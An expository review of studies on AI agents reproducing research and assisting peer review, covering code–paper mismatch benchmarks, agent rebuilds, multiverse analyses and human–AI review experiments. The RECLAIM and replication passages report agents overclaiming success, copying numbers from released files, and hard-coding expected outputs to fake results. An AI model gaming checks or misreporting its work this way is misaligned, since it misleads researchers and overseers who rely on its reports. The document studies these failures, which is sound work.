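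Agents save people time. Nadgir and colleagues had five people with degrees in data science try to reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without Codex. Sessions without Codex lasted about 2.1 times as long, and five of those 25 hit the three-hour limit, while none with Codex did. Codex finished 19 of its 25 sessions without help. The participants were co-authors of the study, and nobody verified that the reproduced results were correct, so this is evidence only about speed. People who do the work by hand may also learn more about the code, which could help them spot mistakes in it.

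### Why a matching number is weak evidence

Suppose researchers want to know whether a training course raises people's earnings. They have a list of 100 people who took the course and 100 who did not, and they merge it with payroll records. The payroll file has one row per job, so anyone with two jobs appears twice in the merged data, and the code treats every row as a separate person.

Everyone in the untrained group has one job that pays $300 a week. In the trained group, 60 people have one job at $300 and 40 have two jobs at $200 each, for a total of $400 per person. The trained group therefore earns an average of $340 a week, $40 more than the untrained group. But the code uses one row per job, so it averages 60 rows of $300 and 80 rows of $200 and gets $243. The paper therefore reports that training lowers earnings by $57 a week.

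An agent that reruns this code will get minus $57, the same figure as the paper, although the true difference is plus $40. Rerunning it on another computer or with another agent will give the same wrong answer. A match rules out some problems, such as a mistyped table or a result from a lost version of the code, but it doesn't rule out the error in the merge.

Such errors occur in published work. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* tested teams on published studies, some of which had known coding errors, such as incorrectly merged datasets. Teams led by ChatGPT in 2024 reproduced 37% of results. Teams could reproduce the published numbers without fixing the coding errors, so the organisers made error detection a separate task.

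### Comparing the paper with the code

A reviewer could catch the payroll mistake by comparing the paper's description, "average earnings per worker", with the line of code that averages over jobs. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tests this skill with 92 real mismatches and 543 artificial ones. Programmers had reported the real ones on the code-sharing site GitHub, or researchers had described them after trying to reproduce a paper.

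In one real case, a paper describes part of a neural network that multiplies its signal by one set of numbers and adds another. In the code, both sets first pass through a sigmoid, a function whose output always lies between 0 and 1. So the code can only shrink the signal and add a positive amount, whereas the paper's formula can also enlarge the signal or subtract from it. Rerunning the code wouldn't reveal this mismatch, but someone who built the network from the paper would get a different network.

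Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models the paper and code together and asked for a list of mismatches. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real mismatches. Models were best at noticing when the code lacked a step described in the paper, and worst at noticing when the code did something important that the paper left out. To find a missing step, a model can take each step in the paper and look for it in the code. To find something the paper left out, it has to decide which of thousands of lines of code the authors should have mentioned.

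When the models received only the code, their detection rate on the real mismatches fell by about half, so they could still identify many without seeing the paper. They may have remembered the paper from training or used descriptions left in the code folder. Most of the leading models also did worst on the most recent papers, so they may be less reliable for reviewing unpublished work.

*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) improved the results by having agents search in both directions. One agent lists specific claims from the paper, and another looks for the code that implements each one. Other agents then start from important parts of the code and look for their description in the paper. Two more agents discuss apparent mismatches, because a short description can often fit several correct programs. A filter removes details that don't matter to the paper being checked. For example, code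 that stores numbers at lower precision is essential in a paper about saving memory, but may be irrelevant in one about a new classifier.

| System, all using GPT-5.4 | Mismatches found, of 92 | Invalid reports |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 54 | 5 |
| Several agents searching both ways, without discussion or filter | 69 | 24 |
| Dude | 74 | 5 |

The counts in the table follow from the published percentages. Dude also found 45 valid mismatches in 20 recent conference papers, and the single agent found 29. Each made three invalid reports. Nobody knows how many mismatches those papers contain, so the detection rate on new work is uncertain. The 92 real mismatches come mostly from AI research, so the detection rate may differ in other fields.

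SciCoQA also leaves out ordinary bugs, which it defines as faults independent of the paper's description. Depending on how the authors described their analysis, the payroll mistake might count as a bug, so a system with a perfect score on this test could still miss it. Dude also misses about one in five known mismatches, so an empty report doesn't show that the paper and code agree.

### Rebuilding an experiment from its description

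If a paper describes its method fully, another researcher should be able to write new code and get a similar result. Writing new code is a stronger check than rerunning the old code, because new code is less likely to contain the original bugs. Anyone who rebuilt the earnings study from a clear description would probably count each worker once and find the $40 gain.

In an early test, PaperBench, agents had to rebuild 20 machine-learning papers from 2024. The best agent scored 27%, compared with 41% for human experts. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents on 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. The researchers chose one central result from each paper in advance, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images, and gave each agent a budget of computing time.

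| What the authors released | What the agent has to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 41% (14 of 34) |
| Code and data | Train the model, then run the experiment | 27% (9 of 33) |
| Data only | Write the code from the paper | 15% (5 of 33) |

Even with everything available, the best agent succeeded far less often than the best agents on CORE-Bench. One reason is that Salunkhe and colleagues tested four cheaper models and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost. The rates are therefore probably well below what the strongest models would achieve. The tasks were also harder, since agents had to find the right settings themselves and nobody had confirmed that the results could be reproduced on the same computers.

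The failures may be more informative than the rates. In 63 of 400 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. In nine, it repeated a number from the released files instead of measuring one. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most agents gave up or declared themselves finished with plenty left.

Agents reported success in 128 runs. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as an auditor, confirmed 73 successes overall. It traced each reported number to the run that produced it, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but the auditor confirmed success in only ten of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, with 19 reported and 27 confirmed. A journal that used such agents would need to inspect the logs regardless of what the agents reported.

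A failed rebuild is also very weak evidence against a paper. In 76 runs, the agent ran the experiment faithfully but didn't reproduce the target number. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent, random variation, different hardware or the original paper caused the mismatch, because no person had repeated the experiments.

Agents do much better when the experiment consists of counting and comparing existing records. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026), an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt 20 studies of SEER, a large US cancer registry, from the papers and data. It reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims, with numerical claims counted as reproduced if the result was within 5% of the published value. Of the 420 failures, 251 involved missing or revised data and only 48 were clearly due to agent errors. The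 rate for a single study ranged from 53% to over 99%. Because one wrong claim did not count against the rest of a paper, the average is not comparable with the rates in *RECLAIM*.

An agent can come close to a published result and still do bad science. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) hid one figure in a paper and gave an agent an hour to recreate it. The agent could draw a convincing curve by hard-coding the expected values, that is, writing them directly into its program. The judge was therefore another model with access to the agent's code. It scored the figure's appearance, but also how faithful the experiment was, how well it supported the claim, how well it used computing time, and its scientific integrity.

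Falck and colleagues trained a small model, Faraday, on this kind of task and let it use GPT-5.5 to write code. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks from scientific fields outside its training. They report that it was more likely than the larger models to implement the mechanism behind a claim instead of hard-coding outputs. Part of its lead may come from its training, which rewarded it for scoring well with the same kind of judge. However, human experts also preferred its work in cases where the judge did.

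### Trying other reasonable analyses

Even when the code is correct, a result may depend on a choice that another researcher would have made differently. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents the same ten years of trading data for a stock-market fund and asked, among other things, how fast trading volume had grown. The middle half of the answers spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Nearly all of this variation came from whether the agent measured volume in dollars or in shares. Either measure is defensible, but a rising share price increases the dollar total even if people trade the same number of shares.

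A multiverse analysis deals with this by running many reasonable combinations of such choices and counting how often the conclusion holds. In Gao and Xiao's system, one agent lists the choices open to the researchers, and a second rejects the invalid ones before anyone has seen the results. A third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the third agent's code. The process takes hours and costs tens of dollars per paper.

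The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten studies they were given from a leading management journal, then ran 1,755 alternative estimates. The direction of the effect usually held, but in six of the ten studies, fewer than a fifth of the valid analyses kept both the direction and statistical significance. In one, 95% of the analyses agreed on the direction, but only 3% were also significant. The main reason was that the original analysis had calculated uncertainty at too fine a level. If a policy applies to whole cities, for example, a thousand residents of one city don't provide a thousand independent tests of it.

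A finding can be true even when few alternative analyses give significant results. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) covers 324 papers and finds that, on average, only 25% of the alternative analyses supported a paper's claim about the direction of an effect. It acknowledges that a real effect can lose significance when an alternative adds noise or measures something slightly different. The agents also reproduced only 42% of the main estimates they tested, in part because they often lacked the authors' data and code, so some of the apparent fragility may come from poor reconstructions.

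The results also depend on who decides which alternatives are reasonable. In the cancer registry study, an agent changed one choice at a time, such as which patients to include, and flagged 55 of 579 fully reproduced findings because an alternative seemed to undermine a main conclusion. Experts reviewed ten of the flags. They rejected nine because the agent had not shown that a defensible alternative changed the result in an important way, and they wanted to look further into the tenth. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable false-alarm rate, but they are a reason to treat Gao and Xiao's figures with caution, since agents largely decided which analyses were valid in that study.

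Alternative analyses can also carry over a mistake in the data. In the earnings study, an agent could remove unusually high wages, adjust for age or use a different statistical test. Unless it also checked the merge, every analysis would still count some workers twice.

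## Do people find more errors with a model's help?

Few experiments have compared the number of errors found by people with a model's help and people without it, and the two most informative ones had opposite results. Contractors reviewing short pieces of code caught more bugs with the help of a model trained to criticise code, while social scientists checking published studies found fewer serious errors with ChatGPT's help. Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of either with a current model.

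### Social scientists with and without ChatGPT

Brodeur and colleagues ran the experiment with social scientists between February and November 2024 but did not publish it until May 2026, when *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. At seven one-day events, they randomly sorted 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, into 103 teams of about three people, then randomly assigned each team to one of three groups.

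The 33 human-only teams could not use AI, while the 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. The 35 AI-led teams had to do the whole task through ChatGPT. They uploaded the article, code and data without reading them, and if ChatGPT could not run the analysis itself, they could run only the code it gave them. The organisers trusted these teams to follow these rules. Both groups with ChatGPT had paid subscriptions, mainly to use GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and had to take an hour of training.

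Each team received a study from a leading journal in economics, political science or psychology. The team had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up). The organisers knew of unpublicised errors in the studies, such as wrongly merged datasets and inconsistent control variables. They classed an error as major if it could affect the claim under test, for example by changing the outcome variable.

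| Result per team | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the chosen results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Average major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Average minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Human-only teams found, on average, 0.95 more major errors than AI-assisted teams. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 20 (p = 0.049). After adjusting for the event, the software, team size and members' seniority, Brodeur and colleagues put the gap at 1.02 errors (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74, p = 0.006). AI-assisted teams found more minor errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44, or 0.42 after adjustment). AI-led teams found fewer major errors than human-only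 teams both before and after adjustment (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001).

### How firm is the loss of major errors?

The number of major errors was one of two main measures of error detection, so the researchers did not pick it from a long list after seeing the results. But the human-only teams varied widely, finding 1.70 major errors on average with a standard deviation of 2.57, so a few teams must have found many while most found one or none. Human-only teams that used Stata, a statistics program popular with economists, found more major errors than all the other groups. ChatGPT could run Python itself but had no built-in support for Stata, which may explain part of the gap.

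With so much variation, a repeat experiment would need about 68 teams per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.95 errors without adjustments. Experiments half that size tend to overestimate the effects they detect, so the true loss may well be smaller.

The same experiment gives a weaker result when teams are compared by the percentage of errors they missed. Across all three groups, the average team missed 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about. AI-assisted teams missed four percentage points more than human-only teams, with a confidence interval from five points fewer to 14 points more. The two measures can differ because a count gives the most weight to studies with many errors, while a percentage weights every study equally. Together they make it unlikely that ChatGPT helped much, but they don't rule out serious harm.

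The type of error may also matter. The two groups found almost exactly the same number of errors in data preparation, which would include the faulty merge in the earnings example. But AI-assisted teams found 0.60 fewer errors in the regressions themselves (p = 0.072), such as inconsistently specified standard errors. A person usually has to understand what the analysis is meant to do to notice one of these, and someone who hands the code to ChatGPT may never work that out. This is only a guess, because the comparison was exploratory and the difference could be due to chance.

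ChatGPT did not noticeably increase false alarms. AI-assisted teams raised 0.36 fewer than human-only teams and AI-led teams raised 0.22 more, but both differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25 and 0.64). Many AI-led teams reported no errors at all, which kept their number of false alarms down. The 103 teams averaged 0.68 false alarms and 1.90 real errors, so about one in four reported errors was wrong. People and the ChatGPT models of 2024 were thus no more precise than the model reviewers of 2025 and 2026 described earlier, although the tasks were very different.

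### What the participants said

In April 2025, the researchers held six focus groups with 25 of the participants. Members of AI-assisted teams said ChatGPT had sped up their work. The measured times don't support this, since their teams took 11 minutes longer on average to reproduce the results, though that difference could be due to chance. Members said they gave ChatGPT small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, and kept the important decisions for themselves. They also said subtle errors still needed human expertise.

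Members of AI-led teams described growing tired of writing prompts and getting stuck in long debugging sessions. ChatGPT followed made-up lines of reasoning and could not keep track of long material. The participants already knew the main results when they spoke, so their accounts may partly be after-the-fact explanations.

None of this explains why AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors. They may have spent time writing prompts instead of reading code, or trusted ChatGPT when its output listed no problems. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that participants may have shifted some responsibility to the AI. They offered every participant co-authorship regardless of performance and paid nobody, so a team that wanted to finish early had little reason not to leave the work to ChatGPT. Referees are usually unpaid too, so the lack of pay is less of a flaw here than it would be in a study of professional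 auditors.

Skill with the tool may also matter. AI-assisted teams with a lot of AI experience seemed to find errors faster than human-only teams, and to find more of the minor ones. But these subgroups were small and the estimates imprecise. AI experience also wasn't randomly assigned, so these people may simply have been better programmers.

The 37% success rate for AI-led teams is now out of date. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers that people had already reproduced. For the three best agents, the new estimate had the same sign as the original more than 85% of the time, and fell within the original's 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time. The AI-led teams had the easier job of running existing code. Models have also become better at finding errors, and the best system in Litvak's test caught 71 of 100.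 If the team experiment were repeated now, AI-led teams would probably do much better, but it is harder to predict whether AI-assisted teams would overtake people working alone.

### Contractors with a model trained to find bugs

OpenAI became interested in this question because it pays people to rate its models' answers and trains the models on those ratings, so training can reward mistakes that the raters overlook. In an early experiment, OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could see a model's critiques.

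McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied code rather than summaries. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to comment on Python programs written by ChatGPT. To make test cases, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to keep only bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. A separate set contained ChatGPT's own bugs, which contractors had caught during ordinary rating work.

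Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience then reviewed programs, spending about 50 minutes on each. They could run the code and consult manuals. Those working with CriticGPT received a form already filled in with its comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. Other contractors rated the finished critiques. They had a description of the bug but did not know who had written each critique.

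CriticGPT working alone caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone. Contractors who had its comments wrote far more comprehensive critiques than unaided contractors, meaning that they less often left out a clear and severe problem, but their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, though more than unaided contractors. OpenAI reports that a second contractor preferred the assisted critique to the unassisted one more than 60% of the time.

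The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. They mostly filtered the model's list, which is useful if the list contains most of the bugs but does little to catch the ones it leaves out.

Part of the gain may also have come from people writing more down. McAleese and colleagues concluded that unaided contractors did so much worse than the models mainly because the contractors made fewer comments. Lack of specialist knowledge came second and the difficulty of the bugs third. As with the *BMJ* referees, some people may have noticed a problem and stopped there. A form that already contains several comments makes it easy to submit a longer review.

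Another of their tests used answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had already rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of them, a second person read the answer and the critique, and 24% of the time agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave flawless-rated answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

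The fourfold difference exaggerates how much the critiques helped people find errors. The 24% comes only from answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and these were probably worse than average. Some people may also have accepted wrong criticisms. Still, a critic would be worth having even if it led people to real faults in somewhat fewer than 24% of the "flawless" answers it flags.

### Why the two experiments disagree

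The most obvious difference is the kind of help people received. CriticGPT was used only to find faults, and every assisted contractor started with its list. The social scientists had a general chatbot and had to decide what to ask it, so a team could use ChatGPT only to fix file paths and never ask whether the regression was wrong. The social science experiment is therefore better evidence about giving checkers a chatbot than about giving them a finished review.

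The material was also much harder for a 2024 model. McAleese and colleagues used short programs in a single file, and warn that they did not study bugs spread over many lines. A published study comes with an article, an appendix, datasets and several scripts, and an error may be a mismatch between two of them. Current agents can search all of these files, so this disadvantage has probably shrunk.

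Finally, CriticGPT was better than the contractors at the task, whereas ChatGPT was worse than the social scientists. But relative skill alone is a poor guide to whether a particular tool will help. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better on average than either did alone when the people were the more skilled. The social scientists don't fit that pattern, since they were much better than ChatGPT at finding major errors and still did worse with it.

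A programmer with a ready-made list may also stop looking elsewhere. The code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, discussed in the next section, addresses this possibility.

### User studies with newer models

Recent user studies mostly measure whether people like a model's review. Teo and colleagues had researchers upload their own manuscripts to a review system built mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and collected feedback from 38 sessions. Participants rated the system 4.25 out of 5 for overall benefit and 4.04 for improving the manuscript, on a scale starting at 1. Of the comments they rated, they agreed with 92% of those on their paper's strengths but only 68% of those on its weaknesses.

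Authors know their own papers well but also have reasons to defend them, so their agreement is a questionable test of whether a criticism is right. Participants who found the system more critical tended to call it less helpful, although the correlation was weak (−0.29). A company that tuned its reviewer to please users might therefore make it less critical.

Authors rated the same system well, but its main review component missed most of the errors when Teo and colleagues ran it on withdrawn papers whose authors had explained what was wrong. It identified the stated error in 16% of cases, or 26% if comments about a similar problem are also counted. Most of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, which the system wasn't designed for, and some of the authors' explanations were vague.

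In Google's paper-checking pilots, too, far more participants found the comments helpful (92.1%) than reported a significant error in their theoretical results (*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, 2026). Comments can also help by improving the wording, and many of the papers may have had no serious error to find.

The ICML 2026 trial randomised the use of current models, but it measured review quality by area chairs' ratings. Reviews of papers under the policy that allowed some use of models scored 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and adjusting for length halved the difference. Kim, Deng and colleagues found no difference in quality when they compared reviews of the same paper by reviewers randomly assigned to the two policies. They also cite a 2022 NeurIPS experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews padded with useless text. Ratings like these could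 rise because of a model's fluency and fail to reflect any change in the number of errors people catch.

The programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues did count missed defects, but it gave nobody a separate model to criticise the agent's code.

### What a decisive trial would measure

The design closest to a proper test is still only a plan. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), which mainly describes a system for automating research, proposes a pilot trial with 50 students from one laboratory. Each student would review four manuscripts from a set of ten. The students would first submit a review that they could not later change. Half would then receive a model's critiques, and half would continue alone for the same length of time. When the plan appeared in August 2026, the researchers had not obtained ethical approval or begun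 recruiting.

The equal time matters because people may find new errors just by rereading a paper, and a trial without it could credit the model for those discoveries. Everyone reviewing a given manuscript with the model's help would also see the same critiques, finalized before the trial, so differences in prompting skill could not affect the result.

At least three experts would list each manuscript's major issues in advance. The main outcome would be the share of these issues that each student reports. Students may also find real problems that the experts missed, so a separate panel that doesn't know which students had help would judge any additional concerns. Serious criticisms that are wrong would count as harm, and so would correct criticisms that a student withdraws or weakens without good reason after the first review. The model's help would count as a net benefit only if students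 found more major issues and neither kind of harm increased beyond a limit set in advance.

A decisive trial should also separate the errors the model flags from those it doesn't. Here is an invented result for papers containing 100 major errors.

| Errors | Number | Found by people alone | Found by people with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| Not flagged by the model | 40 | 12 | 6 |
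| All | 100 | 30 | 48 |

People with the model find 18 more errors overall, but only half as many of the errors it didn't flag. The total alone would make the trial look like a clear success, even though people would have found fewer errors with the model's help if the researchers had filled the papers with errors it misses. A journal could use both rows, and the earlier formula for a person and a model working together, to estimate the result for its own mixture of errors.

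The trial would also need far more people than the pilot. The *BMJ* referees' scores on one paper had a standard deviation of 1.9 errors out of nine, or about 21 percentage points. If the students varied as much, 25 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 17 points. Detecting a difference of five points would take about 280 in each group. Having everyone review several papers should reduce the number of people needed, because each person's score would depend less on luck with a single paper.

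The participants should be working referees, and the papers should come with code and data. Some of the papers should be ones that experts have judged sound, so that the trial can show whether people reject a good paper because of a model's false alarm. Adding a group that receives critiques from another human referee would also help, since an editor with doubts about a paper can often ask for one more human opinion instead of running a model.

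The model tested in such a trial will probably be out of date by the time the results are published. The researchers could make the trial useful for longer by keeping the papers private and recording exactly how people without a model performed on them. Another team could then test a newer model on the same papers with new referees, and include a smaller unaided group to check that the original baseline still holds.

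## Does a model's review narrow where people look and what they approve?

A model's review can lead a referee to approve a faulty paper in two ways. In the classifier example, the referee might never open the script that splits the data, because the model's review doesn't mention it. This is attention narrowing, or looking mainly at the places a machine has flagged. Alternatively, the referee might notice the shared test items but lower the standard for approval, treating them as a minor point because the model's review was favourable overall.

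Looking too narrowly and approving too readily can produce the same undeserved score, so we can't tell them apart from scores alone. The most direct evidence on narrowing is an experiment with programmers and GPT-4 that counted the faults they reported. The evidence on approval comes mostly from conference scores, and nobody knows which faults those reviewers noticed.

### Developers with a ready-made review

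Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience to review short programs, such as a stopwatch and a maze generator. Each of the six programs had a Java and a Python version, and the researchers planted 48 issues across the 12 versions. Most of the issues, such as duplicated code or documentation that no longer matched the program, made the code harder to maintain. The rest made the program do the wrong thing.

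Each developer reviewed a different program under each of three conditions. In one, they wrote a review from scratch. In another, they started with a review by GPT-4, whose comments they could keep, reword, delete or add to. In the third, they started with a list of every planted issue. The researchers wrote this list and had ChatGPT reword it, but told the developers it was automatically generated. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 for each condition.

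| Result | No review supplied | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average issues supplied | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Average supplied issues kept | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Average issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |
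| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

On average, developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised. This is higher than 7.1 out of 8.8 (81%), presumably because the researchers averaged the percentages from each review. Reviews that started from GPT-4's comments were longer and listed about four more issues than those written from scratch, but they contained no more of the planted issues.

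Many of the additional issues GPT-4 raised were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and the additional ones 1.6. For instance, GPT-4 suggested that a method might benefit from more comments, which both raters considered a low-severity point. It missed a bug that made a number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

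The experiment was too small to show that GPT-4's review made no difference. In the researchers' regression, the odds of finding a planted issue were almost identical with and without the review, but given the standard error, the review could have had any effect from halving the odds to doubling them. If unaided developers find 50% of the issues, developers with the review might find anywhere between a third and two thirds. The differences in time and confidence could also be due to chance. The median times were closer together than the averages, at 42 minutes with the review and 37 without.

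### The issues GPT-4 missed

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had kept all of these and found half of the rest, they would have reached 71%. The earlier formula for a person and a model working together, mk + (1 − m)h′, shows how far short of this they fell. Here the model's share m is 0.42 and the total is 0.50. If developers kept every correct flag, so that k = 1, their detection rate on the unflagged issues was

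h′ = (0.50 − 0.42) / 0.58 ≈ 0.14.

If they kept only 89% of the correct flags, h′ rises to about 0.22. The lower figure may be closer to the truth, because people probably keep correct comments about real faults more often than the average comment. They kept nearly all the comments in the complete list, where every comment was correct.

The estimated detection rate on unflagged issues (h′), 14 to 22%, is far below the 50% that unaided developers found overall, but it depends on treating a median as an average. If developers with GPT-4's review found 55% of the issues on average, h′ would be 22 to 30%, and if they found 45%, it would be 5 to 13%.

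The issues GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find. If that were the whole explanation, unaided developers would also have found only 14 to 22% of them. To reach 50% overall, they would have needed to find 89 to 100% of the issues GPT-4 flagged, which seems unlikely. If they instead found 70% of the flagged issues, they would have found about 36% of the others, and starting from GPT-4's review would have cut that rate roughly in half. The study's data are public, so someone could check how often the unaided developers found what GPT-4 had missed.

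### Fewer lines between them

Developers who started from GPT-4's review together commented on 371 distinct lines, 23% fewer than the 484 for developers who started from scratch. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in both conditions, so the total was lower because developers who had GPT-4's review commented on the same places more often. For the Java version of the number converter, three developers working from scratch raised eight issues in places that neither of the others mentioned, compared with three such issues from the three developers who had GPT-4's review.

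Some of this overlap was inevitable because everyone who reviewed a given program with GPT-4's help received the same comments. People who kept those comments would comment on the same lines even if they had read the whole program carefully. The complete list is a better test because it contained only four issues on average, so there was less to copy. Developers who received it still covered only 407 distinct lines. This suggests that a list draws people towards the places it mentions, though the researchers report no statistical test of these totals.

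People still looked for other problems. By subtraction, they added an average of 4.7 issues to GPT-4's review and 5.6 to the complete list, compared with 7.7 when they wrote everything themselves. Some drop is expected because some of the issues they would have found were already listed.

When people were given the complete list, nearly all the planted issues reached their final reports, which also shows that people will use a good review. They spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, five more than people working from scratch, perhaps because they still had to understand each comment and compare it with the code. Every comment on the list was correct, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have rejected a wrong one.

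Factors other than machines also influence where reviewers look. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 106 participants in which changing the order of the files changed which bugs people found. They were more likely to find bugs in the files they read first. In another experiment, with 85 participants, seeing existing review comments helped people find particular types of bug they would otherwise have missed. A list of comments can therefore also widen a search if it reminds people to look for a kind of fault they had forgotten.

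### When people think a machine wrote the code

The 2026 eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* found no sign that people read code less carefully when they think a machine wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as written by a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and included the prompt it had supposedly received. Each section had the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code could not explain the result.

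The eye tracker recorded how long people's eyes rested on each section and how far they jumped between resting points, with shorter jumps suggesting close reading rather than skimming. Participants spent longer on the labelled code, about five seconds more on a six-line section that took 15 seconds on average, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, more on a more complex 25-line section. The jumps were about the same length with and without the label, although many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. Participants may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 of them said they had used.

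These results are evidence against the idea that any sign of AI makes people careless, but weaker evidence about model reviewers. Participants saw a label giving the code's supposed author, not a list of faults. Someone can distrust a machine's code and still rely on its criticism of other people's code. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many people found them.

The label did change what some people looked for. Twelve of the 32 said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less focused on logic. Khojah and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which reviewers of supposedly machine-generated code shifted their gaze from the code to its tests. People can therefore spend as much time reading, or more, while paying less attention to the part that contains the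 fault.

### Higher scores from reviewers who use models

The best-known estimate of AI's effect on approval comes from Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*. They ran a commercial detector of machine-written text on the 28,028 reviews for ICLR 2024 and, after correcting for false positives, estimated that at least 15.8% were AI-assisted. They compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper, so differences between papers could not affect the result. The AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.19).

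To estimate the effect on acceptance, the study matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper that had none. Both had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, or 4.9 points if their other scores averaged between 5 and 6, close to the threshold.

The matching cannot remove differences between reviewers. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write a review may be busier, less expert or more generous than the paper's other reviewers, and might have given the same score without it. The detector also couldn't distinguish a reviewer who asked a model for an opinion from one who only had it improve the English.

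*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) used a different detection method and found a larger difference. Among ICLR papers from 2024 and 2025 that had both human and AI-assisted reviews, the AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.24 points higher when people had written the paper and 0.34 points higher when the paper itself appeared AI-assisted. They were lenient mostly towards weak papers. When a separate human reviewer had given a paper 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews averaged about 0.4 to 0.5 points more than the other human reviews. The gap almost disappeared for papers that this reviewer rated highly.

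A small rise in one score can plausibly explain the effect on acceptance. ICLR 2024 papers had about 3.8 reviews each, so adding 0.14 points to one score raises the paper's average by about 0.04. Under the model Sharma and colleagues fitted to ICLR decisions, that would increase the odds of acceptance by about 13%, close to the 13.8% increase that Russo Latona and colleagues found.

Small differences in scores matter because many papers are close to the acceptance threshold. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) report in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that six in ten first-round ratings at ICLR 2025 were a 5 or a 6, just below and just above the threshold. ICLR 2027 moved to a four-level scale, and papers had about three reviews each by early November 2026. In a simulation of that conference, 17% of papers scored above the cutoff and 21% scored exactly on it. With places for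 32%, about seven in ten of the tied papers would get in by lottery, and one reviewer raising their score by one level would guarantee a tied paper a place. Real decisions also depend on discussion and on the area chair, so one score rarely decides the outcome by itself.

### Wholly machine-written reviews at ICLR 2026

The earlier figure, that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were entirely AI-generated, comes from *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). Pangram sells the detector, which labelled 15,899 reviews as fully generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. The conference allowed reviewers to use models for grammar and spelling, but warned that having a model write the whole review could break its code of ethics.

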